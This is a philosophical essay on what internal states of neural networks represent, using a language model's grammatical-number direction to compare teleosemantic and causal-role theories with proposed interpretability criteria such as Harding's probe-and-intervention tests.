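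Accepting weaker correlations does not make room for error either. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, observes that correlations can be more or less reliable but that there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. The resulting difficulty is the disjunction problem. Suppose that an animal sees 50 horses, 40 cows by day and 10 cows on dark nights. An internal state H occurs whenever it sees a horse and whenever it sees a cow on a dark night, but at no other time. We would like to say that H means "horse" and that the animal mistakes some cows for horses. But H correlates better with something else:

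| Candidate content of H | True when H occurs | Information that H carries about it |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 83% of the time | 0.61 bits |
| Horse, or cow on a dark night | 100% of the time | 0.97 bits |

If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, then a state H that an animal enters when it sees a horse, or a cow on a dark night, means "horse, or cow on a dark night". The animal therefore makes no mistake when a cow triggers H. We can reclassify any error as correct by adding its cause to the state's content.

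The number direction has the same problem. It reads plural in each of the following cases, and the last three columns show whether each candidate content is true:

| Text so far | Next verb in the text | "The subject is plural" | "The subject or the nearest noun is plural" | "A plural verb comes next" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | are | true | true | true |
| The key to the cabinets | is | false | true | false |
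| The key to the cabinets | are (the writer's slip) | false | true | true |

Correlation favours the middle content, on which the direction is never wrong.

In an early reply, Dennis Stampe proposed that only causes operating under normal conditions determine content. A dark night is not a normal condition for viewing cows. Fodor doubts that we can say what is normal without knowing what a thing is for. A thermometer's column varies with air temperature if there is a vacuum in the tube, and we count the vacuum as a normal condition because thermometers are for measuring temperature. The diameter of a coin in somebody's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. Since the coin isn't for measuring either, nothing makes one of them its content and the other a background condition.

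Normal conditions also don't settle which link in a causal chain a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state caused by dogs, which could mean "dog" or "dog's image on the retina", since both are present in good light. In a language model, the chain runs from the words through every earlier layer, so the number direction could represent the words or the layer below.

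Fodor later tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to functions. On his theory, painted mules can cause "zebra" thoughts only because zebras do, while zebras would cause them even if mules did not. This asymmetry is why the thoughts are about zebras. Applying the theory to the number direction means asking whether "cabinets" would still move it if plural subjects did not. The answer depends on which weights we imagine changing, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them.

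### Dretske on learned functions

In his 1981 book, Dretske proposed that learning determines content. For example, a teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure still has the content it acquired during training, so the child has a false belief.

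Dretske also asks why a child's concept of water doesn't mean "oxygen", since everything the child learns to call water contains oxygen. He answers that rust and air contain oxygen too, and the child does not respond to them. Researchers can similarly test whether a network represents plurals or just words ending in "s" by using words like "sheep", which can be plural, and "bus", which is singular.

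Fodor thought this proposal was hopeless. He saw no principled way to say when the learning period ends, and he noted that the theory left no room for innate information to be false. His main objection was that if the child would have called an airplane a bird during training, the training had connected the structure with "bird or airplane". Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. But then content would depend on the teacher's intentions, which already have content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming any.

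These objections are weaker for neural networks. Training ends at a known step, the weights usually stay fixed afterward, and we can restrict the theory to what the network learned. The corrections come from a calculation that compares the network's output with the training data. People choose the data and the calculation, but nobody's intentions are an input to the algorithm that changes the weights.

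Dretske's second book on the subject, *Explaining Behavior* (1988), made function central. Feser (2010) illustrates the idea with a faulty doorbell. We take its ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, even when nobody has, because the bell's function is to indicate this. The bell gets its function from us, but Dretske needed functions that arise naturally. In his account, a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning recruits it as a cause of behaviour *because* it indicates that thing.

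Natural functions can leave open what a state represents, as Dretske's own example of marine bacteria shows. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet can guide them to the surface instead. In that case, the internal magnets are wrong if they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but right if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues more generally that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

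### Millikan and Neander on selected functions

Ruth Millikan focuses more on what uses a signal than on what produces it. *Teleosemantics*, by David Papineau, applies her distinction between producers and consumers to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listener's response helps the listener survive.

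This theory doesn't need a reliable correlation between a signal and what it represents. Suppose a needless climb uses one unit of a monkey's energy, and ignoring a leopard does harm equivalent to losing 100 units. Climbing is then the better response whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1%. If only one call in 20 is correct, the call still means "leopard", because those rare cases explain why monkeys respond to it. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, reports that Millikan used very cautious warning signals to show that many representations are not natural signs. L'Hôte (2009) considers the ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories over Fodor's.

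Karen Neander also bases content on natural selection, but she looks at what causes a state. In her theory, a perceptual state represents what it has the function of responding to. Toads have cells that fire when something small and dark moves past, and toads with such cells caught more prey. According to Neander, the cells represent something small, dark and moving. On Millikan's approach, they represent food, because snapping benefits the toad only when it catches food. If a toad snaps at a moving piece of cardboard, its cells misrepresent the cardboard on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

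Critics of Millikan object that the toad cannot distinguish food from cardboard, so "food" seems too rich a content for its cells, while critics of Neander object that a toad that snaps at cardboard has plainly made a mistake. The same choice arises for the number direction. Its consumers are the later layers that produce the verb, and they succeed when the verb matches the text. Millikan's approach therefore suggests that the direction represents "a plural verb comes next" or the grammatical fact that explains it. Neander's approach suggests that it represents a property of the preceding words to which the earlier layers learned to respond.

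Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a problem for the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, which derive a state's content from what it tracks. These theories have difficulty allowing for states that are wrong in the same way every time. Everybody's experience of colour would be wrong in this way if nothing in the world were really coloured, which may be the case.

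### Block on causal role

Ned Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) defends a theory in which a state's role largely determines its meaning. The role includes how perception produces the state, how it combines with other states in reasoning, and how it affects decisions. On this theory, the number direction would represent plurality because plural nouns and words such as "these" shift activations one way along it, and this shift makes "are" and "apples" more likely. A state with no effects, or with effects unrelated to grammar, would not have this content.

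A state's errors are also part of its role. If "cabinets" regularly moves the direction, role theorists must explain why that is a mistake and not part of the direction's meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related objection in *Holism* (1992). Two people rarely draw exactly the same inferences, so if every inference contributes to meaning, they rarely mean the same thing by a word. Retraining a model on one new document would likewise change the contents of many of its states. To avoid this, role theorists would have to specify which parts of a state's role determine its content.

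Block's theory has two factors, a state's internal role and its connection to things outside the head. Role alone is not enough because many different things could fit the same pattern, which is the weakness Newman found in structure. The connection needs its own theory, such as a causal one.

### Shea on explaining success

Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts with a task function, which is an outcome that a system produces robustly across a range of circumstances and that selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. He then looks for internal states with exploitable relations to the world, which may be correlations or, as in a map, correspondences between structures. On his account, a state represents the condition whose relation to it most directly explains how the system performs its task.

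In Shea's account, correct representation helps explain success and misrepresentation helps explain failure. If the task is to produce verbs that agree with their subjects, the model usually succeeds because the direction correlates with the subject's number. On "The key to the cabinets", it fails because the direction indicates a plural subject when the subject is singular. If the direction instead represented that the subject or the nearest noun is plural, it would be correct here, because "cabinets" is plural, and misrepresentation could not explain the failure.

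Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to linking representation with success. Somebody who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a state enable *robust* behaviour, which small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. Shea could reply that the map got its content from the successful journeys that such maps have made possible. A network rewarded in training for choosing the wrong verb is a different case, because it succeeds at its task when it chooses that verb.

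The reply shows that what the number direction represents depends on how its task is described. If the task is to predict the next word in real text, including writers' mistakes, "a plural verb comes next" may explain the direction's success better than "the subject is plural". Goldstein and Levinstein's edits would succeed on either description.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey asks why we should call such states representations at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that a theory must describe the job a state does as a representation, a demand he calls the job description challenge. He thinks that responding reliably to something isn't enough. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when somebody pulls the trigger, and the gun fires because it does, but nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks that mere detectors fail the challenge,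 but that parts of an internal model can meet it, because a system can use the model to work something out, as a traveller uses a map.

His worry applies to machine learning. Yetman quotes a 2017 paper in which Ramsey complains that "representation" has come to mean anything "causally relevant to the processing", which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". Calling the number direction a representation may be vacuous in this way. Plural words shift the activation along it, and that shift makes plural verbs more likely, so we could describe the process as a chain of causes without mentioning content.

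Alex Morgan (2014) replied that Ramsey's two categories are not distinct, because detectors can meet the conditions for being internal models. A thermometer's possible readings are ordered in the same way as the temperatures they indicate, so the thermometer shares a simple structure with what it measures.

A different reply accepts the challenge and describes the job. For Yetman, representations are proxies that let a system respond to things that are not immediately present. Four conditions are jointly sufficient:

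1. The state carries information about a feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink used to print it. It doesn't represent the ink, because a traveller reading the map doesn't use that information.

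In "The keys that the man lost are", several words separate the subject from its verb. A recurrent network has to carry the subject's number across these words in its state, so the state stands in for something absent. This is less clear for a transformer, because its later layers can still use the activations for "keys". The firing pin also meets Yetman's conditions if we count firing a bullet as behaviour related to the trigger. Somebody who shares Ramsey's intuition will therefore want a further condition, such as that the same state has several uses. Goldstein and Levinstein's example suggests one way to check for this, by testing whether the direction that controls "apples" also controls verbs.

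### Whether training gives states a function

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it, as natural selection does for an organism. Training tends to keep weights that reduce prediction errors, as selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness. They think it is irrelevant that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the error, because both training and selection are processes of optimisation.

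A single weight shows how this could work. Let $a$ be 1 when the number direction reads plural and −1 when it reads singular, and let $w$ be the weight from this direction to the verb "are". If the next word is "are", $y$ is 1, and if it is "is", $y$ is 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "are", and $\eta$ the size of the training steps. With the usual measure of error, one step of gradient descent changes the weight by

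$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - p)\,a$$

Suppose $p$ starts at one half. The step is then $+\eta/2$ when the direction matches the verb and $-\eta/2$ when it does not. If they match in 95% of cases, the average step is $0.45\eta$, so the weight grows. If the direction were unrelated to the verb, they would match half the time and the average step would be 0.

The direction therefore becomes a cause of "are" because it indicates plural verbs, which is very close to what Dretske required in 1988. The way training changes the weight also answers part of the disjunction problem. When "is" follows "The key to the cabinets", training lowers the weight, so the weight grew in spite of this case. We can therefore exclude "the subject or the nearest noun is plural" as what the direction represents. But if a writer slips and puts "are" after the same phrase, training raises the weight. Training rewards the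 direction for predicting what people write, even when their grammar is wrong. Somebody who prefers "the subject is plural" can answer that most plural verbs are plural because of their subjects, so this content explains nearly all the growth.

In a real network, training shapes the direction and the weights that read it at the same time. Some states persist only because training does not select against them, and these states have no function, no matter how much information they carry.

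In Millikan's theory, basic functions belong to things that exist as copies of earlier things. A heart has the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped it and so helped to produce more hearts. An activation on a new sentence has no such ancestors. However, *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) also describes derived functions, which products get from the devices that make them. An activation could get its function from the weights that produce it, or from the training process that produced the weights. A product can fail to perform its function when the device that makes it operates in conditions unlike those in which it normally succeeds. The number direction can therefore be wrong even when the weights have not changed since training.

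Theories that rely on history have the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether they represent anything. If somebody drew random weights that happened to equal those of a trained model, the two networks would behave identically on every input, but only the trained one would have states with functions. Donald Davidson made the same point in 1987 about an exact double of himself that lightning accidentally creates. A defender can accept this result because such coincidences almost never happen. But the result means that nobody could prove that a network represents something by examining its weights and activations alone.

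### Text and the world

Grammatical number is a convenient example because it is a property of the text. "These scissors are sharp" takes a plural verb even if there is only one pair, so training favours tracking the grammatical number of "scissors" over the number of objects. Claims that a model represents cats, or the location of Paris, are harder to defend if the model has learned only from text.

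In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will not understand when an islander describes a newly invented catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view of what the octopus can represent. They point out that the octopus carries information about the catapult if it can predict what people will say about the device, but that we don't know whether it has internal states with the right structure, effects or history. They also suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

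A model may be able to represent cats even though it has no direct contact with them. Goldstein and Levinstein note that cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects the two. They also borrow an example from Stampe, in which a barometer's reading can represent a storm even though neither causes the other, since both depend on a drop in air pressure.

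Some evidence suggests that models learn how things in the world relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, examples linking names for shades of red to numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then predict codes for shades of blue that were not among the examples. This suggests that the model's colour concepts have a structure similar to ours, but Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone may not determine what the concepts refer to.

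In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use function to explain how a model's internal states could refer to things in the world. They separate several meanings of "grounding" and argue that this kind of reference is the relevant one. They argue that a model can achieve it in two ways. Fine-tuning on human preferences can reward answers for being true, which gives the model's states functions that involve the world. In some limited domains, predicting text may be enough, if the predictions succeed because the model tracks the world. They conclude that a model needs neither a body nor inputs other than text, and that having them would not guarantee reference.

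The first route brings back the disjunction problem, because people can only reward answers that *seem* true to them. If they make the same mistake often enough, training rewards the model for repeating it. A state that helped produce those answers could have the function of tracking truth or of tracking what the raters believe. The second route is similarly ambiguous, because a state could have the function of tracking the world or of tracking what people write. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to sceptics that representing the world may be a good way to predict text, for instance in a physics textbook. This shows that prediction and representation are compatible, but it takes experiments to determine whether a particular state tracks physics or only the wording of textbooks.

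### Which trivial cases remain

The theories differ in which trivial cases they exclude. The table applies them to C, the unit that carries information but affects nothing, and to a network with random weights:

| Theory | Unit C | Untrained network | Possible contents of the number direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988) | excluded | excluded | The subject is plural, or a plural verb comes next |
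| Millikan | excluded | excluded | A plural verb comes next, or the grammatical fact behind it |
| Neander | excluded | excluded | The subject is plural, or the words have forms that indicate this |
| Block | excluded | allowed if its states have the right roles | Whatever fits the role, unless the second factor decides |
| Shea | excluded | excluded | Whatever best explains success at the task |

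Requiring a state to have a function also rules out many of the contents that unrestricted alignment maps allow. The two-bit network receives $P$ and $Q$ and outputs $P$, yet with a suitable map it met the causal conditions for representing whether $P$ and $Q$ differ. But if the network learned this task by gradient descent, tracking $Q$ never helped to reduce its errors, so training gave no state the function of indicating whether the bits differ. Block's theory does not rule out this content, because the map supplies a state with the required role.

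The theories do less to restrict vehicles, because they mostly assume that we have already picked out a state and want to know its content. In the two-bit network, the coordinate that the map assigned to the difference between $P$ and $Q$ also identifies $P$, so we could call it a vehicle for $P$ instead. Another map would give another vehicle with the same content, and the history of training gives us no reason to prefer either one. Shea addressed vehicles in neural networks in 2007 and linked them to a network's ability to handle new inputs.

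Philosophers still disagree about how much these theories have achieved. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports no general agreement on how to separate the causes that determine content from those that do not. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, recounts a conversation in which three philosophers who had worked at Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The post credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress, though.

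Researchers can use phrases such as "The key to the cabinets" to find out which words move the number direction, and they can edit the direction to find out what it controls. If two theories agree on all these facts but disagree about whether the direction was wrong, we can't settle the disagreement by measuring the network further. We would have to choose between the theories on other grounds, such as which content better explains what the model does.

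## Criteria proposed for neural networks

Researchers can test a network for representations without first choosing between these theories. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three conditions that many philosophers endorse and describes an experiment for each. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks that followers of Millikan, Neander, Block or Shea can adapt, and does not claim that they define representation. But Harding says interpretability researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient for it.

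### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides a network $S$ in two at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the later layers turn $h(s)$ into the output $S(s)$. A task $D$ is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that the task produces,

$$h(D) = \{h(s) : s \in D\}$$

because a single activation does not vary and so carries no information by itself. The pattern represents a property $Z$, such as the number of a sentence's subject, if it meets three criteria:

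1. Information: the pattern carries information about $Z$.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for the input $s$.

The test for information uses a probe $g_Z$ that maps an activation to a probability for each value of $Z$. The pattern meets the criterion if some probe's average error on new inputs is below a chosen threshold.

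To test for use, a researcher removes the information about $Z$, leaves everything else in place and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read $Z$. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let $G_Z$ be the set of probes that could plausibly resemble the way the later layers read $Z$. An intervention $a$, which turns one activation into another, has to make every successful probe in this set less certain:

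$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. Harding calls this the ablate condition. The intervention must also meet a control condition, which says that the plausible probes for any other property $Y$ should predict almost the same as before:

$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For input $s$, the network uses the information if an intervention that meets both conditions worsens the output in the way we would expect from losing $Z$.

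The test for misrepresentation corrects the information instead of removing it. Let $q$ be the true distribution for $Z$, which gives a probability of 1 to "singular" if the subject is singular. A "correct" intervention moves every successful probe in $G_Z$ closer to the truth,

$$D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

and again meets the control condition. If it improves the output in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented $Z$. Researchers should therefore test for use on inputs that the network handles well, and for misrepresentation on its failures.

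Interchange interventions cannot fully replace this test. They copy in a state that the network produced for another input, so the researcher has to assume that the network represented that input correctly. Harding points out that they show what would happen if the network were in that copied state, which may differ from what would happen if its state were correct.

### The tests applied to grammatical number

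Harding discusses a model that has to continue "The man with the children" with a verb. Suppose that one coordinate of a layer, $n$, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and that another coordinate records tense. Suppose also that a probe for number and the model's later layers both compute the probability of a plural as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4.6n}}$$

With these invented values, we can run both interventions, using "The key to the cabinets" as the failure:

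| Text and intervention | $n$ | Probe's probability of "singular" | Probe's entropy (bits) | Model's probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the children, unedited | −1 | 99% | 0.08 | 99% |
| The man with the children, number ablated | 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| The key to the cabinets, unedited | 1 | 1% | 0.08 | 1% |
| The key to the cabinets, number corrected | −1 | 99% | 0.08 | 99% |

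Ablating the subject's number makes the probe uncertain and does not change the tense coordinate. The model can no longer choose between "is" and "are", so it was using the number. If it had switched to "was" with a probability of 99%, its output would also be worse, but this would not show that it had used the number. Harding would take that as a sign that the intervention had disturbed another property.

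In the second sentence, the correction reduces the probe's divergence from the truth from 6.6 bits to 0.01 and makes "is" the likely verb. The activation therefore misrepresented the subject as plural. As on Shea's theory, whether this counts as misrepresentation depends on the task. If the writer mistakenly wrote "are", the same correction makes the output worse.

The researcher also has to choose $Z$ beforehand. If $Z$ is "the subject or the nearest noun is plural", the activation for "The key to the cabinets" is already right, so there is nothing to correct. Probes for both properties can only read $n$, so no edit to $n$ changes one prediction without changing the other. Harding accepts that when a researcher cannot separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which one the pattern represents.

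### Which probes and which properties

These tests depend on which probes belong to $G_Z$. Harding provisionally suggests that the probes should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same type should perform as well, but calls the full specification of $G_Z$ an open problem.

If the set is too small, a researcher can miss information that the network uses. Iterative null space projection, an existing technique, trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses from the activations, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding notes that a non-linear probe may still succeed afterwards, so later layers might still extract the information. The technique can also remove directions that encode other properties, which would violate the control condition.

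If the set contains every possible probe, no intervention can meet the ablate condition. A successful probe has to do well on real activations, but this doesn't determine what it predicts on edited ones. For any edited activation, some successful probe will predict $Z$ with complete certainty, so its uncertainty has not increased. Allowing unlimited decoders, which made the information definition trivial, therefore makes it impossible to test for use.

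The control condition has a similar problem, because no edit can preserve every other property. For example, if a sentence doesn't mention a key, changing the subject's number also changes whether "the subject is plural or the sentence mentions a key" is true of it. Researchers therefore need a finite list of properties to preserve. Harding recommends including any property that features in a plausible explanation of the network's behaviour, keeping the edit as small as possible, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

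Harding also proposes a way to build the list into the search for an intervention. Starting from the original activation $h^{(0)}$, the researcher adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

$$L\big(h^{(k)}\big) = L_{CE}\big(q,\, g_Z(h^{(k)})\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y\, L_{CE}\big(g_Y(h^{(0)}),\, g_Y(h^{(k)})\big)$$

where $h^{(k)}$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between two distributions. The first term rewards moving the probe for $Z$ towards the target, and the others penalise disturbing the probes for the listed properties. The weights $\lambda_Y$ express how much the researcher cares about each of them.

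### Yetman's objections to error and tasks

Yetman proposes four conditions, including robust behaviour. They match Harding's on information and causal use, but they do not require a particular task or that misrepresentation be possible.

Besides the map held the wrong way round, Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Someone who drives only on highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains success or failure by itself. The example is a stronger objection to Harding's test than to the criterion. The map misrepresents the side streets, so it meets the criterion, but correcting them would not improve a highway driver's journey, so the test would not detect the error.

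Yetman does not tie representation to a particular task, because a claim about one task explains too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a claim that a model represents grammatical number should help explain its choice of nouns as well as verbs. But Yetman also requires robustness, and accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment. For example, BERT sometimes classified one sentence as following from another because the second contained all the words of the first. This shortcut works on common test sets but fails on sets that researchers designed to expose it.

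Yetman recommends using small probes to test whether a system can exploit information. If a simple probe can decode a property, a larger network should be able to as well. Keeping the probe small avoids crediting the network with the abilities of a powerful decoder. However, a successful probe shows only that a network of that kind could decode the property, not that this one can, as unit C illustrates.

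Researchers then intervene on the state to test its causal role, although a lack of effect does not prove that it has none. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same time, when either would have destroyed it. Units A and B in the small network are redundant in this way, so a researcher has to switch off both to see an effect. Switching off C never has an effect, even in combination with other units.

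Yetman argues that Othello-GPT meets all four conditions, citing the linear probes for "mine" and "yours" and the edits that changed its predicted moves. Researchers also trained the model on games that left out a quarter of the game tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full tree, so it had not just memorised sequences of moves.

Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them could still be a representation. But Yetman uses the condition about causal role to exclude contents, such as the ink used to print a map, and the account would be trivial without some exclusions of this kind.

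### Further requirements for belief

Somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot is lying needs to know what it believes, as well as what it represents. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: when a researcher decodes the representation, the results are mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs.
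- Coherence: the results are logically consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works in different domains, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as an agent relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's belief representations to be accurate, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which has to start with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. Accuracy alone is too weak, because researchers can only test it on settled facts, where "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein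 examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 to detect a model's beliefs. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations, even after some training on other negated sentences.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a coherent representation can still have the wrong content. For example, a representation of what is true in a world just like ours, except that Paris is in Italy, would be perfectly coherent.

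Together, the requirements exclude more than any one of them does alone. Accuracy rules out truth in the imaginary world. Coherence can help rule out "true and easy to verify online" if the test includes obscure statements, because neither an obscure statement nor its negation has this property.

Uniformity is harder to define. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model stores truth along one dimension but reverses the direction for some subjects, the researcher is using different methods of decoding. A linear probe could not read such a code across subjects, but a probe with a hidden layer could detect the subject and reverse the direction when necessary, which is another exclusive-or. That probe would be one decoder that works for every subject, so to count it as two methods, we again need a limit on what a single decoder may compute.

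Yetman regards accuracy, coherence and uniformity as conditions on belief, not on representation in general. A state can represent the colour of a disc without having anything to do with truth. Yetman also thinks the use requirement should specify a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Concepts in parts of a model

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a definition with only two conditions. A part $U$ of a model represents a learned concept $C$ if:

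1. $U$ becomes active when the model receives instances of $C$.
2. Removing or manipulating $U$ removes or changes the role of $C$ in the model's predictions.

Freiesleben is thinking of scientific models rather than minds. For example, the variable $m$ in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass because increasing $m$ increases the predicted force. Freiesleben sets no separate condition about error.

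Freiesleben uses the definition to challenge claims that single units of image classifiers represent human concepts. Some of these claims come from network dissection, a method Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the region of an image that strongly activates a unit with the region people have labelled, for example, "airplane". The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if the score was above 0.04, and the best examples they showed reached only about 0.30. In the classifier ResNet, they linked up to 37 units to airplanes.

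The evidence for the second condition is also weak. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, although one case reached 50%. Freiesleben concludes that single units probably do not represent these concepts, and expects that even removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. Redundancy like that of units A and B could make this prediction wrong.

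Freiesleben's conclusion leaves open whether larger parts of the model represent the concepts, because the definition allows a part to be a variable, a parameter, a mathematical relation or a composition of these. If any composition counts, then any function of the activations is a part of the model, and the definition has the same problem as unrestricted alignment maps.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts Freiesleben's two conditions as a working hypothesis for entries in sparse autoencoders. Automated tools usually label an entry from texts that activate it, which addresses only the first condition. Researchers then artificially strengthen the entry to see whether the output changes to match the label. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, strengthening a "transit infrastructure" entry to five times its maximum changed a model's directions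 to a shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in Llama 3.1, but found that it depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing entries with similar themes. These results leave unclear how reliable an effect has to be before an entry meets the second condition.

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classifies the philosophical assumptions of research papers, such as whether they treat structure in a network as something researchers discover or something the design imposes. Working alone, Culcu classified five papers and found that three treated structures as human constructions. This is evidence about what some researchers assume, but it does not provide a test for whether a given activation represents anything.

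### Three difficult cases

We can compare the other four proposals on cases that cause trouble for simpler definitions. One is an untrained network that a researcher reads with a very powerful decoder. Another is unit C, which a simple probe can read but later layers ignore. The last is the parasite feature that seemed to show Llama3.1-8b using a carry in addition. Editing this feature changed the answer as the carry should, but the model could add almost as well without it. A dagger marks verdicts that follow from the definitions but that the authors do not state:

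| Proposal | Untrained network | Unit C | Carry feature | What the researcher must still choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Passes information; fails use, apart from chance effects † | Fails use if plausible probes are linear; otherwise no test is possible † | Depends on the list of properties to protect † | The plausible probes and the protected properties |
| Yetman | Fails robust behaviour † | Fails causal role | Fails the definition but can pass an intervention test † | The size of the probes and what counts as robust |
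| Herrmann and Levinstein | Can pass everything except use † | Fails use | A similar feature for truth could pass if interventions are the only test of use † | What counts as one method of decoding |
| Freiesleben | Fails functional role † | Fails functional role | Passes if manipulated, fails if removed † | What counts as a part and how active it must be |

If an untrained network's layers are injective, a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct the sentence from an activation and look up the facts in an encyclopedia. The results would be accurate, coherent and uniform, because the decoder would consult the same encyclopedia every time. The network would then meet three of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements because of information supplied by the decoder, so only the fourth, use, could rule it out.

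Even requiring that a network use the information does not automatically exclude every untrained network. If a random weight connects the number coordinate to the verb, it is as likely to favour the right verb as the wrong one. In half of these networks, plural subjects would therefore make "are" slightly more likely, perhaps raising its probability from 50% to 50.5%, and ablating the number would remove this advantage, which is the kind of loss expected when a network uses number. Harding treats larger losses as stronger evidence and lets the threshold depend on what we want to explain, so a researcher would need to compare the trained network's loss with those of random copies.

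All four proposals are meant to exclude unit C. Mallory makes the general point in *Representation in LLMs* by distinguishing the ways a medium can vary from the variations a system's operations are sensitive to. We can add ways for the medium to vary without adding operations that use them, as with C.

However, we get this verdict from Harding's test only if we limit the probes. Suppose the layer contains the bits $P$ and $Q$ as well as $C$, which stores whether they differ. A linear probe can read the difference only from $C$, so the researcher can ablate this information by changing $C$, and the output stays the same. A probe with a hidden layer can also compute the difference from $P$ and $Q$. To make that probe's output uncertain, the researcher would have to disturb $P$ or $Q$, which the control condition forbids. That leaves no permitted intervention, so the test cannot show that the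 network ignores $C$.

The definitions and the experiments that apply them can give different verdicts on the carry feature. Yetman requires the state to have a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour, and the parasite seems to have almost none. But editing it changes the answer in the way Yetman's intervention test looks for. Removing it is a better test of its causal role, although the small loss of accuracy isn't conclusive, given Yetman's point about redundancy. Freiesleben's definition allows the researcher either to manipulate the part or to remove it, and the verdict depends on which they do. A parasite for truth could similarly combine a direction that separates true from false statements with one that controls whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

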